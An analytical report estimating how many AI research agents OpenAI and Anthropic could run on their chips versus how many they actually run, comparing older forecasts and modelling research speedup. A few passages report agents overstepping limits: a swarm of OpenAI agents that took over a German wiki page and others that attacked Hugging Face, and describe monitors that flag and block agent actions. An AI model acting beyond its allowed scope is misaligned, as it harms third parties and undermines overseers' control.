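The example gives research half of OpenAI's chips, matching the company's 2025 split, and assumes that agents get a fifth of that half. Agents then use 10% of all OpenAI's chips, about twice the best guess for what research agents use now, which leaves four fifths of the research compute for experiments and training. The last row counts only hours. Even its low figure is large compared with the number of people in the field. Epoch AI guessed in October 2025 that the leading developers together employed around 10,000 people, not all of them researchers.

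The weakest assumption is in the second row, where dividing by 2.53 treats every chip in the fleet as a fraction of a GB300, even though OpenAI had many older chips.

### Correcting for older chips

GB200s and GB300s made up about 40% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. They probably made up a larger share of OpenAI's. The 1.3 gigawatts that OpenAI added in 2025 averaged about 1.04 million H100e per gigawatt, which matches a mix of two thirds Blackwell chips and one third H100s, by power. If the new capacity had that mix, OpenAI would have ended the year with roughly 1.07 million H100e of Blackwell chips and 0.67 million H100e of older ones.

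The older chips add very little capacity when the model is large. In AgentPerf, a GB300 ran 41 times as many agents as an H200, and about 24 times as many per megawatt of chip power, based on figures in Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. If all of OpenAI's older chips performed like H200s, they would use more than half of its electricity but run about 4% of its agents. The whole fleet would equal about 440,000 GB300s instead of 690,000, and each agent count in the table would fall by 36%.

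GB200s may lower the count further, because a GB200 rack has only 13.4 terabytes of memory, compared with 20.7 for a GB300 rack. If GB200s made up 56% of OpenAI's Blackwell chips, the same share as worldwide, and memory size set the limit, capacity would fall by another fifth.

The correction matters most when agents take the whole fleet. A fifth of the research half is 174,000 H100e, or about 69,000 GB300s, well within the roughly 420,000 Blackwell chips OpenAI had. It could have run all its research agents on Blackwells and left the older chips to smaller models and experiments. The table's 69,000 to 340,000 agents would then need no correction for the H100s. But training runs compete for the same new chips, so OpenAI may not have divided its work that way.

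### The same calculation for December 2026

OpenAI's chip stock has roughly tripled since then, to about 5.5 million H100e. Nearly all of the added chips are probably Blackwell or newer, so older chips now make up only about 12% of the total and the correction for them is small.

Epoch AI also broke down its industry-wide estimate by model, which gives a better figure for agents per chip. It estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 30 million to 60 million agents on Claude Fable 5. If those chips equal about 33 million GB300s, as the DeepSeek V4 Pro figures imply, one GB300 can run 0.9 to 1.8 Fable 5 agents. Fable 5 is Anthropic's model, but it is a reasonable stand-in for a large model OpenAI might use in its own research.

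| Step | End of 2025, corrected for older chips | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Compute stock | 1.74 million H100e | 5.5 million H100e |
| GB300-equivalents | 0.44 million | 1.9 million |
| Frontier agents per GB300 | 1 to 5 | 0.9 to 1.8 |
| Running agents, if every chip runs agents | 0.44–2.2 million | 1.7–3.5 million |
| Running agents, on the research half | 0.22–1.1 million | 0.9–1.7 million |
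| Running agents, on a fifth of the research half | 44,000–220,000 | 175,000–350,000 |
| Working-hours equivalent of that fifth | 0.18–0.92 million | 0.7–1.5 million |

The low end has grown fourfold and the high end only 1.6-fold. The high end for 2025 assumes a frontier model that takes less compute to run than Fable 5, and moving to a larger model uses up much of the compute a developer gains from new chips. The December 2026 figures are too high if OpenAI's best internal model is larger than Fable 5, and too low if OpenAI runs its research agents on a smaller one.

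### What the same money buys at list prices

Spending offers a way to check the estimate without counting chips. OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about $50 billion, or $5.7 million an hour. Steinberger's Codex bill works out to about $18 per agent-hour, and Anthropic reported about $22 for its automated alignment researchers. At those prices, the entire budget would pay for 260,000 to 317,000 agents running at once throughout the year.

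At $2 per H100e-hour, the same $50 billion would rent an average of 2.9 million H100e over the year, equivalent to 1.1 million GB300s. Those chips could run 1.1 million to 5.6 million frontier agents, roughly 4 to 20 times as many as the price method gives.

Most of the smaller gap exists because list prices are higher than chip costs. Anthropic probably spends 30 to 40 cents on serving compute per dollar of revenue. At that ratio, the budget would run about 650,000 to 1.06 million agents, close to the low end of the chip method's range.

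The remaining gap, up to the high end, has several possible causes, and the evidence does not distinguish well between them. The serving costs include idle chips, Steinberger's sessions may have been unusually heavy, and 5 agents per GB300 may be too high an estimate for long sessions on a large model.

Li and Bye's revenue estimate implies a still higher price. They estimate that a fifth of the compute would bring in $2.6 trillion to $5.3 trillion a year. If the ends of that range correspond to the 30 million and 60 million Fable 5 agents that all of the compute could run, the price is about $50 per agent-hour in both cases. OpenAI's $50 billion would then run only 114,000 agents. But the chips behind a Fable 5 agent cost about $2.75 to $5.50 an hour, at $5 an hour for a GB300. A price-based figure is therefore a fair estimate of what an outside customer could run, but not an upper limit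 for OpenAI.

### Which factors matter most

Changing one value at a time from a central case shows how the factors compare. The central case for the end of 2025 has 1.74 million H100e, with 10% of them running research agents at 1 frontier agent per H100e. An hour of agent work equals 0.2 hours of human work, and the hours factor is 4.2. This gives 174,000 running agents, or about 146,000 researcher-equivalents on tasks that agents can do.

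| Factor | Low value | High value | Researcher-equivalents | High result ÷ low result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output per agent-hour (human hour = 1) | 0.055 | 3.6 | 40,000–2.6 million | 65 |
| Share of stock running research agents | 2% | 70% | 29,000–1.0 million | 35 |
| Frontier agents per H100e | 0.4 | 5 | 59,000–730,000 | 12.5 |
| Blackwell share of the stock | 40% | 100% | 100,000–230,000 | 2.3 |
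| Compute stock | 1.25 million H100e | 2.19 million H100e | 105,000–184,000 | 1.7 |
| Hours factor | 2.8 | 4.4 | 98,000–153,000 | 1.6 |

Output per agent-hour has the widest range. The high value assumes that a model's tokens are equivalent to human thought. The low value is the least favourable of the METR results, halved to account for failures and checking.

The share's rank among the inputs depends on the question. The 70% figure suits an upper bound because it assumes the developer stops every experiment and training run. For an estimate of what OpenAI's agents were doing on an ordinary day, 2% to 10% is a more sensible range, and the share ranks third, with a fivefold effect. If the question is only how many agents are running, output per agent-hour doesn't matter. The share then has the largest effect on a bound, and agents per H100e has the largest effect on an ordinary-day estimate.

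The 12.5-fold range for agents per H100e covers frontier models only. A developer using a model like DeepSeek V4 Pro could run about 23 agents on each H100e, 58 times the low value, so if the model is left unspecified, agents per H100e is nearly as uncertain as output per agent-hour. Some of that uncertainty would cancel out in the number of researcher-equivalents, because agents on a weaker model presumably produce less.

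For a fixed date, the compute stock matters less than almost anything else in the table, although outsiders have studied it most closely. It matters more over time, because the stock has tripled in a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of its recent publications, puts the TPUs that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026 at 2 million H100e, more than OpenAI's entire stock nine months earlier.

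### Setting every factor high

For the end of 2025, the largest plausible values are a stock of 2.19 million H100e, 70% of it running research agents, and 5 agents per H100e. Together they give an upper bound of 7.6 million agents running at once. If each agent counts as 15 researchers, the figure based on thinking speed, the bound is about 115 million researcher-equivalents, nearly 800 times the central case.

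For December 2026, the largest plausible stock is 8 million H100e, and the same steps give 28 million running agents and about 420 million researcher-equivalents. The figure of 5 agents per H100e already assumes that every chip is a GB300 or better. Correcting the 2025 bound for the estimated mix of chips would lower it from 7.6 million agents to 4.9 million, but that mix is inferred from two power figures, so 7.6 million is the safer bound.

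These bounds exclude the chips that serve OpenAI's customers. Including them would raise the number of agents by a factor of 1.4, which is small compared with the effect of the other choices. Converting 28 million agents into 420 million researchers multiplies the estimate by 15, and this step has the least evidence of any in the calculation.

### Forecasts made before 2025

Several well-known forecasts have also given numbers in the millions or hundreds of millions, and most of the differences between them come from a few inputs. Before 2025, forecasters had little evidence of how much compute any developer had, and most of them reasoned from training instead. Training a large model takes far more compute than running one copy of it, so a developer that has just finished training can run a great many copies on the same chips.

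Holden Karnofsky, who helped lead the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, argued in 2022 that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same compute to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A training run of 10<sup>30</sup> operations would give a figure of that size, about 320 million copy-years, if each copy needed 10<sup>14</sup> operations a second. That is about 180 times the 1.74 million agents that OpenAI's whole stock of compute could run at the end of 2025, at one agent per H100e.

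About a factor of 9 of that difference comes from the compute. OpenAI's 2025 stock would perform about 1.1 × 10<sup>29</sup> operations in a year at its peak 8-bit speed, so the assumed training run would occupy it for nine years. The other factor of 20 comes from the compute per copy. An agent that occupies a whole H100e reserves about 2 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, though memory keeps it from using most of them, while the 10<sup>14</sup> figure is a guess about the human brain.

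Lukas Finnveden derived a more general result, that a costlier training run leaves room for more copies. Processing a training token takes about three times as many operations as writing a token afterwards, since training also has to work out how to adjust each parameter. The compute used to train a model on D tokens can therefore write about 3D tokens:

> copies = 3 × training tokens ÷ (length of training run in seconds × tokens per second per copy)

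A larger model takes proportionally more compute both to train and to run, so model size cancels out and only the amount of training data remains. Many developers at the time followed a scaling rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. Under that rule, data and parameters each grow with the square root of training compute, so a run that uses 100 times as much compute supports 10 times as many copies.

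Tom Davidson, a colleague of Karnofsky's at Open Philanthropy, did this calculation for GPT-4 in 2023. He assumed that its training run used 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations over 115 days, or 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> a second. He inferred from the scaling rule that the model had about 500 billion parameters, and so needed about 10<sup>12</sup> operations per token. The training chips could then generate 3 million tokens a second, enough for 300,000 copies at 10 tokens a second each. Davidson assumed that GPT-5 would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which gives 3 million copies, and that GPT-6 would have the same increases again, which gives 30 million.

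GPT-5 did not follow that pattern. Epoch AI guesses that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, fewer than Davidson assumed for GPT-4. Yet his total for GPT-5, 30 million tokens a second, is close to the roughly 26 million that OpenAI's research chips could produce at the end of 2025, at 1 agent per H100e and 30 tokens a second per agent. The agreement is probably luck, because two errors seem to have cancelled. The model needs far less arithmetic per token than he assumed, but agents read long inputs, and memory limits keep the chips from using most of their arithmetic speed.

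Reinforcement learning also weakens the derivation, because a developer can spend a great deal of compute on a model's practice sessions without making the model larger. The number of tokens in the original training data is then a poor measure of how much compute the developer has.

Davidson's 2023 report on how fast AI might take off gives a much larger number, about 3 trillion copies. He supposed that 10<sup>37</sup> operations were available in the year of the first human-level AI and that a tenth of them ran software researchers at 10<sup>16</sup> operations a second each. The count is so high because of the total compute he assumed, since a tenth of it is about nine million times what OpenAI's 2025 chips could perform in a year. The share is ordinary, and the compute per copy is higher than the brain-based guess, which lowers the count.

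Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, forecast perhaps 100 million researcher-equivalents in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He set aside half the chips for experiments and assumed that a person thinks at 100 tokens a minute. He also assumed that the cost per token of the best models would stay about flat, as it had from GPT-3 to GPT-4, because more efficient methods would offset the growth in model size.

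His forecast requires about 600 billion tokens an hour, almost exactly what OpenAI's whole December 2026 compute stock could generate at 1 agent per H100e and 30 tokens a second per agent. The estimates differ almost entirely because of how many tokens they count as an hour of human work. At 100 tokens a minute, a researcher's hour equals 6,000 tokens. At Epoch AI's thinking speed of 380 words a minute, it equals about 30,000, and in METR's tests GPT-5 used 100,000 to 1 million tokens for an hour of human work. On the METR figures, 600 billion tokens an hour equals the work of 0.6 million to 6 million researchers working around the clock.

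Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, expected in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that the chips used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies by about 2027, each at 10 to 100 times human speed. He based the speed on how fast models read and write, with a page taking perhaps 20 seconds to write. At 400 tokens a page, that is 20 tokens a second, slower than the agents in the central case. This is 10 or more times human speed when compared with human reading and writing, but only about 2.4 times the speed of human thinking at 380 words a minute.

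### Forecasts from 2025

Romeo Dean's compute forecast for AI 2027, from April 2025, is the most detailed of these estimates and uses the same chain of factors as the worked example. Dean forecasts that the leading company will have an average of 15 million H100e by the last quarter of 2027. He assigns 6% of that, about 1 million H100e, to running research agents. He estimates the number of agents from memory speed instead of arithmetic speed, and Epoch AI later suggested the same approach to refine its own count of digital workers.

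Dean's summary and his detailed table do not match. The summary describes a million copies writing 500 words a second, which he calls 50 times human thinking speed. The table lists 600,000 copies at 430 tokens a second, about 40% as many tokens in total. Even this lower total is about 260 tokens a second per H100e, compared with 30 in the central case.

That ninefold difference has several causes. Dean expected the company to have its own chips, built for running models, with twice the memory speed per H100e of an H100. He assumed sessions averaging 20,000 tokens, while SemiAnalysis found a median input of 88,000 in real coding sessions. He also assumed that better methods would shrink the best model from the equivalent of 10 trillion active parameters at the start of 2027 to 2 trillion by the end, even as it became far more capable. Another of his assumptions narrows the difference, because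 his 10-trillion-parameter model needs about 1.25 megabytes of cache per token, about 36 times what Kimi K2.6 needs.

His calculation also shows how much total output a developer gives up for speed. A thousand of the projected chips could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens a second each, or 1,000 copies at 1,350 each. The faster copies write 30 times as quickly but together produce a fifteenth as many tokens.

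The compute side of the forecast has held up well so far. Dean projected that the leading company would average 1 million H100e in 2025 and 4 million in 2026. If OpenAI's stock grew steadily between the available estimates, its averages are about 0.9 million and 3.3 million. Dean's split of compute was less accurate. He projected that about 30% would go to customers in 2025, but the real share was about half. He gave research agents 3% in 2025 and 4% in 2026, and stopped at 6% in 2027 because more agents would leave too little compute for experiments, which take 35% by the end of that year. The 10% in the central case is therefore higher than the share for agents in a forecast of extremely fast progress.

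Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, has used a much smaller illustration of 30,000 AIs, each as good as a top human expert and thinking 30 times as fast as a person. Together they would do as much thinking as 900,000 experts. If a person thinks at 380 words a minute, each AI would write about 250 tokens a second.

Converting the forecasts into tokens per second puts them on one scale. The last column of the table uses the central case's conversion rate of about 36 tokens per second per researcher-equivalent.

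| Estimate | Compute | Copies and speed | Tokens per second | Researcher-equivalents, same conversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson, GPT-4 | Chips that trained GPT-4 | 300,000 at 10 tokens/s | 3 million | 84,000 |
| Davidson, GPT-6 | Chips that would train GPT-6 | 30 million at 10 tokens/s | 300 million | 8.4 million |
| Aschenbrenner | Half of a future fleet | 100 million at 100 tokens/min | 167 million | 4.7 million |
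| AI 2027, end of 2027 | 6% of 15 million H100e | 600,000 at 430 tokens/s | 258 million | 7.2 million |
| Forethought | An illustration | 30,000 at 250 tokens/s | 7.6 million | 210,000 |
| OpenAI central case, end of 2025 | 10% of 1.74 million H100e | 174,000 at 30 tokens/s | 5.2 million | 146,000 |

The three large forecasts differ by up to about 170-fold in their number of copies but by less than twofold in the total tokens those copies write. Aschenbrenner's headline figure is much higher than AI 2027's because he divides the tokens among copies that think at human speed, while Dean divides them among fewer, very fast copies. The conversion in the last column is based on GPT-5's work on software tasks, so it probably undervalues the models in these forecasts. It is of little use for AI 2027's final quarter, since Dean describes those models as far beyond any human researcher.

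Forethought's illustration requires 7.6 million tokens a second. At 30 tokens a second per H100e, that takes about 250,000 H100e, less than 5% of OpenAI's estimated stock in December 2026. Faster output takes more compute per token, as the price of the fast version of Fable 5.2 suggests, so 500,000 H100e or more is a better guess. OpenAI could probably free up that many chips within weeks by cutting back its experiments. It could not yet run AIs as good as top experts on them, because Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra still fell short of Epoch AI's standard for an ordinary employee in November.

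## How many research agents developers actually run

OpenAI has published enough about its researchers' use of agents to compare actual use with the 28 million agents that its chips could run at most in December 2026. In September, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays, each equal to eight hours of agent running time, for every workday of human labour. Jungco (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* that the total includes subagents, which are agents started by other agents.

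Before June, agents ran for fewer total hours than the researchers worked. By October, they ran for 5.7 agent-workdays a day per researcher, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), which summarises an update OpenAI published on November 18. The value of the tokens researchers used, at the list prices outside customers pay (API prices), grew even faster. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, estimated the table's April and June dollar figures from OpenAI's chart.

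| Date in 2026 | Agent-workdays per human workday | Median researcher's daily use at API prices |
|---|---|---|
| April | below 1 | about $50 |
| June | around 1 | about $150 |
| Mid-August | 3.1 | over $600 |
| October | 5.7 | $2,400 |

The rise from August to October fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. Token use varies widely among researchers. In August, one in ten used more than $7,000 of tokens a day, over eleven times the median.

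OpenAI defines "researcher" broadly, as anyone in its research organisation, including people who build infrastructure or manage projects. Its numbers cover most, but not all, of their use of coding agents, because the tools keep changing. Coverage is probably good for work that staff themselves hand to agents. In *How agents are transforming work* (2026), OpenAI reported that Codex produced 99.8% of the output tokens its staff generated each week.

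### From a ratio to a count

At eight hours each, 3.1 agent-workdays come to 24.8 agent-hours per researcher per workday, or about one agent running round the clock. The October figure comes to 45.6 agent-hours, or 1.9 agents per researcher. If the agents stop at weekends, the averages over a whole week fall to about 0.7 and 1.4 agents.

Turning this into a total requires the size of the research organisation, which does not seem to be public. The table therefore uses 1,000 and 5,000 researchers as illustrations. Fortune (2026) reported in March that OpenAI had about 4,500 employees and planned to reach about 8,000. The last row treats all 8,000 planned employees as researchers, which certainly overstates the number of researchers.

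| Researchers | Running agents, mid-August | Running agents, October | Upper bound ÷ agents running in October |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (illustration) | 1,000 | 1,900 | 12,000 |
| 5,000 (illustration) | 5,200 | 9,500 | 2,400 |
| 8,000 (all planned staff) | 8,300 | 15,200 | 1,500 |

The earlier upper bounds are for December 2025 and December 2026, so the last column uses a bound for mid-October 2026. If OpenAI's largest plausible stock grew steadily from 2.19 million H100e to 8 million between those dates, it was about 6.6 million by mid-October. If 70% of it ran agents, at 5 agents per H100e, the bound is about 23 million agents. Even if every employee were a researcher, the bound would be about 1,500 times the number of agents they ran.

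Generous assumptions about hardware explain only a small part of this difference. For 5,000 researchers, the bound uses a larger stock of chips and more agents per chip than the best estimates, which accounts for a factor of about 7 out of the 2,400. The other factor of about 340 comes from the share of chips given to agents. In the bound, agents get 70% of the stock, while 9,500 agents at one per H100e would occupy about 0.2% of the 4.6 million H100e that OpenAI probably had in October. If OpenAI had instead given agents a fifth of its research compute, as in the worked example, it could have run perhaps 15 to 30 times as many.

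### What the agents cost

OpenAI's spending figures suggest that its researchers' agents use more than one H100e each. In August, at least half of its researchers used $600 or more a day at API prices, and a tenth used $7,000 or more. The average was at least 0.4 × $600 + 0.1 × $7,000, or $940 a day. Dividing that by 24.8 agent-hours gives at least about $38 an hour.

That is more than twice the $18 an hour implied by Peter Steinberger's Codex bill. daily.dev's *Peter Steinberger's 100 AI agents racked up $1.3 million in OpenAI tokens* reports that he ran his sessions in a faster, more expensive mode, and that without it the bill would have been about $300,000 a month, or roughly $4 an agent-hour. OpenAI's researchers may use larger models as well as the faster mode, and the $18 figure may be too low.

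If chips account for a third of the list price, each agent-hour cost at least $13 in compute, enough to rent about 6 H100e for an hour at $2 each. If list prices are 4 to 18 times the cost of the chips, as Li and Bye's revenue figures implied, the compute cost is enough to rent about 1 to 5 H100e. The central assumption of one frontier agent per H100e may therefore be too high for the agents that researchers use.

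At 6 H100e per researcher, the agents of 5,000 researchers would have occupied about 33,000 H100e in August, a little under 1% of OpenAI's stock. Median spending per researcher quadrupled by October. If average spending grew as much, agents used about 3% of the stock in October with 5,000 researchers, or 0.6% with 1,000. The earlier guess that research agents use 5% of OpenAI's chips therefore looks somewhat high. But $940 is only a minimum for average spending, and a few very heavy users could make the true average several times higher.

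This covers only agents that people in the research organisation put to work, not the sessions OpenAI runs for reinforcement learning or synthetic data. If the running time includes time spent waiting for tools, it overstates how busy the agents are.

### What Anthropic has published

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced three metrics in September 2026, none of which is a count of agents: how much of the company's research and development its model Claude carries out, how well people oversee its agents, and how the company divides its compute. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026) reports that Anthropic will publish these metrics regularly.

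Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. One Claude model investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and another rated the AI's part in it on Epoch AI's scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). "Led" means AL4, where the AI does most of a task from a broad instruction and a person supervises. None of the work reached AL5, but AI at least collaborated on more than 90% of it.

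The index weights tasks by the human working time they take, so 26% does not mean that Claude supplied 26% of the labour or that research went 26% faster. Claude also rated the tasks by reading the documents afterwards, so it could easily miss what Anthropic's researchers may know, that a task which looks AI-led in the records needed a good deal of thought from someone before it began.

Claude's share of the code is higher still, at over 90% of code contributions in September according to Anthropic's securities filing. Headlines about the company's June report gave two different figures, 80% in The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* and over 90% in The Decoder's, so the share probably depends on which code Anthropic counts. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as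 in 2021–2024. Either a few thousand busy agents or a much larger number of slow ones could produce that much code.

One of Anthropic's oversight figures allows a rough count of its agents. IT之家 reports that it analysed more than a billion decisions its agents made in August. Steinberger's 100 sessions made 7.6 million requests in 30 days, or one every 34 seconds per session. At that pace, a billion decisions in a month would take about 13,000 agents running round the clock.

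This estimate could be wrong by a factor of several in either direction. An agent may make several decisions in one request, which would lower the count, and agents that spend more time waiting on tools would raise it. The agents also work across the company, not only in research. Still, 13,000 agents at one per H100e would occupy about half a percent of the 2 to 3 million H100e that Anthropic probably had in the third quarter. Under the assumptions used for OpenAI's upper bound, 3 million H100e could run at most about 10 million agents, roughly 800 times the 13,000 estimated here.

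### Why the gap is so large

Agents still need a lot of human attention. In the six months before OpenAI's September report, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. The Rundown AI reports that in October agents finished 35% of such tasks without help, up from 13% in March, and 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks, up from 23%. Some of that improvement may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

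The running times also suggest that agents stop when nobody is there to direct them. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers averaged daily peaks of at least four agents at once in October. Four agents working day and night would run for a total of 96 hours a day, but the average was about 46, equivalent to four agents running for eleven or twelve hours each.

How many agents one person can supervise depends heavily on the work. Steinberger's team of three ran 100 agents, about 33 per person, on jobs such as reviewing proposed code changes, scanning for security flaws and removing duplicate bug reports. It is fairly easy to check whether two bug reports describe the same fault, but research decisions are harder to check, and agents are less reliable at them. The Next Web reports that at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched the human researcher's judgement about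 the next step 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

People already can't read every transcript. Anthropic's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 a week for closer inspection, and people review roughly the 50 most serious. If the company ran 800 times as many agents and the systems flagged transcripts at the same rate, they would flag 80 million a week. Anthropic could automate more of the checking, but it would then rely on AI to supervise AI across nearly all of its research.

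Scarce compute is a weaker explanation, at least for the agents themselves. TechBriefly (2026) reported in February that OpenAI researchers working outside language models had funding requests refused or reduced. This shows competition for resources, but it came before most of the growth in agent use. The median researcher's use of agents has since grown from almost nothing to $2,400 a day, which would be unlikely under strict rationing. The shortage probably matters more for the experiments that agents launch. A researcher who already has more ideas than chips to test them on gains little from ten more agents proposing ideas.

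The extra agents might also add little. OpenAI's researchers value the agents they have. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically have given up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to frontier agents. But the question was about having any agents, rather than a thousand times more of them. Researchers whom OpenAI interviewed criticised agents' research judgement and complained of "AI slop". They credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said Codex had helped produce key insights for training its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

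Other evidence also suggests that agents mostly carry out research rather than direct it. High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of the tokens that OpenAI's research agents wrote in August. Epoch AI built a benchmark, InnovationEval, to test whether frontier models can automate AI research, and concluded that they can't yet. Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). If all of Anthropic's current agents less than double its pace of research, the company has no obvious reason to take chips from experiments to run hundreds of times as many agents.

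Safety restrictions seem to have had little effect on the number of agents so far. During OpenAI's training pause and its new limits on Astra, the median researcher's use of agents rose from about $160 a day in July to about $600 by late August. Willison's best guess is that it rose because staff had just gained access to Astra. At Anthropic, a system that checks each agent action beforehand blocked only about one in 47,000 in August.

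Restrictions could still matter a lot for a developer that wanted to run millions of agents. Fortune (2026) reported in September that a swarm of OpenAI's agents, separate from those that attacked Hugging Face, had taken over a German wiki page, and that OpenAI had not disclosed it. A company that has lost track of far fewer agents has good reason to be careful about adding more.

Part of the gap may exist because researchers only began using agents heavily this year. In June the heaviest 1% of Codex users at OpenAI ran more than 60 agent-hours a day, and by October the average researcher ran three quarters of that. But spending on agents cannot keep doubling every month for long. If agents took up 0.6% to 3% of OpenAI's compute in October, then at that pace they would fill the entire half used for research within about five to eight months, even as the total grew. Spending also rose partly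 because each agent cost more, since running time less than doubled between August and October while the median researcher's spending quadrupled.

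## How much faster research goes with more agents

If OpenAI gave agents a fifth of its research compute, it could run perhaps 15 to 30 times as many as it did in October 2026, but its research would speed up by much less. Agents can think and write code, but AI research also needs chips to run experiments. People still have to do whatever agents do badly, and some work cannot start until other work has finished. Forecasters disagree widely about how much these limits matter.

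### Labour and experiments

Economists describe a process like this with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any amounts of the inputs. For AI research, the output is the rate at which algorithms improve, and the inputs are cognitive labour (from people and agents) and the compute available for experiments. Most of the debate uses a function with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number that measures how easily one input replaces the other. If the elasticity is 2 and researchers become 1% more expensive relative to chips, a developer that minimises its costs will use 2% more compute per researcher. With equal weights on the two inputs, the function is:

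> research output = (½ × experiment compute<sup>p</sup> + ½ × labour<sup>p</sup>)<sup>1/p</sup>, where p = 1 − 1/elasticity

Both inputs are measured relative to today's amounts, so today's output is 1. Suppose labour grows 100-fold and experiment compute stays the same. At an elasticity of 0.5, p is −1 and output is 1 ÷ (½ + ½ ÷ 100), or about 2. At an elasticity of 1, the formula becomes √(compute × labour), which gives 10. At an elasticity of 2, p is ½ and output is (½ + ½ × 10)², or about 30.

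| Elasticity | Output with 100 times the labour | Output with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 | 3.7 | 5 |
| 0.83 | 6 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | no limit |
| 2 | 30 | no limit |

If the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is below 1, the two are complements, and the amount of compute limits output however much labour is added. At an elasticity of 0.5, 100 times the current labour gives almost all the gain that any amount of labour could.

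Equal weights are a convenient assumption, but they probably overstate how much agents help. They imply that 1% more labour now helps research as much as 1% more compute. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Sholto Douglas, then a researcher at Google DeepMind, who guessed that the Gemini programme would go about five times faster with ten times the compute. If the elasticity is 1, that implies an exponent of 0.7 for compute, since 10<sup>0.7</sup> is 5. It leaves 0.3 for labour if doubling both inputs doubles output. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, guessed that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of a leading developer's research spending and used that share, about two thirds, as its exponent. With an exponent of one third for labour, 100 times the labour gives 4.6 times the output,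 rather than the 10 times implied by equal weights.

### Dividing one stock of chips

The gains in the table assume that the extra labour takes no chips away from experiments, but agents and experiments share the same pool. Suppose agents supply all the labour and get a share s of the research chips. At an elasticity of 1, output is then proportional to:

> (1 − s)<sup>1 − b</sup> × s<sup>b</sup>

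Here b is labour's exponent, the percentage by which output rises when labour rises by 1%, and s is the share of chips that run agents. Moving a small share d of the chips from experiments to agents increases labour by a proportion d/s, which raises output by b × d/s. It also cuts experiments by a proportion d/(1 − s), which lowers output by (1 − b) × d/(1 − s). Output is highest when the gain and loss are equal, which happens when s = b. If agents get all the chips, there are no experiments and output is zero, however many agents are running.

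The next table applies this to the 2.5 million H100e that OpenAI probably has for research in December 2026 after setting aside a final training run, assuming one agent per H100e. It shows output as a percentage of the most OpenAI could achieve.

| Share for agents | Running agents | Output if labour's exponent is ½ | Output if labour's exponent is ⅓ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25,000 | 20% | 40% |
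| 10% | 250,000 | 60% | 82% |
| 33% | 830,000 | 94% | 100% |
| 50% | 1.25 million | 100% | 94% |
| 90% | 2.25 million | 60% | 39% |
| 100% | 2.5 million | 0% | 0% |

The largest number of agents is the worst choice in the table because it leaves no chips to test the agents' ideas. Running the 28 million agents of the earlier upper bound would have the same problem. A developer can miss the best share somewhat and still lose little output. For example, one that gives agents half its research chips when a third would be best loses 6% of its output.

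At elasticities other than 1, the best share of chips for agents depends on how good the agents are. Suppose agents and experiments have equal weights, an even split of chips is best, and each chip's worth of agents then becomes 100 times as productive. At an elasticity of 1, the best share stays at one half and output grows tenfold. At 2, the best share rises to 99% and output grows about 50-fold. Below 1, agents and experiments are complements, and better agents should get fewer chips. At 0.5, their best share falls to 9%, because a small number of chips now supplies all the labour the experiments can use, and output grows 3.3-fold.

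Human researchers also supply labour, which lowers the best share for agents. At an elasticity of 1, the best share is b − (1 − b) × H/N, where H is the number of human researchers and N is the number of researcher-equivalents the whole pool could supply. If b, labour's exponent, is one third, a developer should run no agents when N is less than twice H. OpenAI is far above that threshold if agents can stand in for researchers. At 0.8 researcher-equivalents per agent, its 2.5 million H100e would supply about 2 million, against a research staff in the thousands, so the best share for agents would be almost exactly a third.

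OpenAI's agents probably used only about 1% to 6% of its research compute in October. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) shows that when a developer minimises its costs, each input's share of research spending equals that input's exponent in the research production function. By that rule, ten times as many agents would raise OpenAI's research output by 2% to 15%, or by a little less if spending includes salaries.

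That estimate is probably too low. A developer's spending shares reflect what it believes about its agents, and OpenAI's beliefs were changing fast. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's July statement that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. With an elasticity of 1 and a fixed exponent, the best share would have stayed the same. So either agents became much more useful or OpenAI had been running too few of them, and both seem likely.

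### The one attempt to measure the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, were the first to estimate the elasticity from developers' own choices. Their data has 27 observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. For each, they estimated the number of staff, the average wage, the rental price of computing and the compute used for research. They assumed that AI did none of the research in those years, which is reasonable for all but perhaps 2024.

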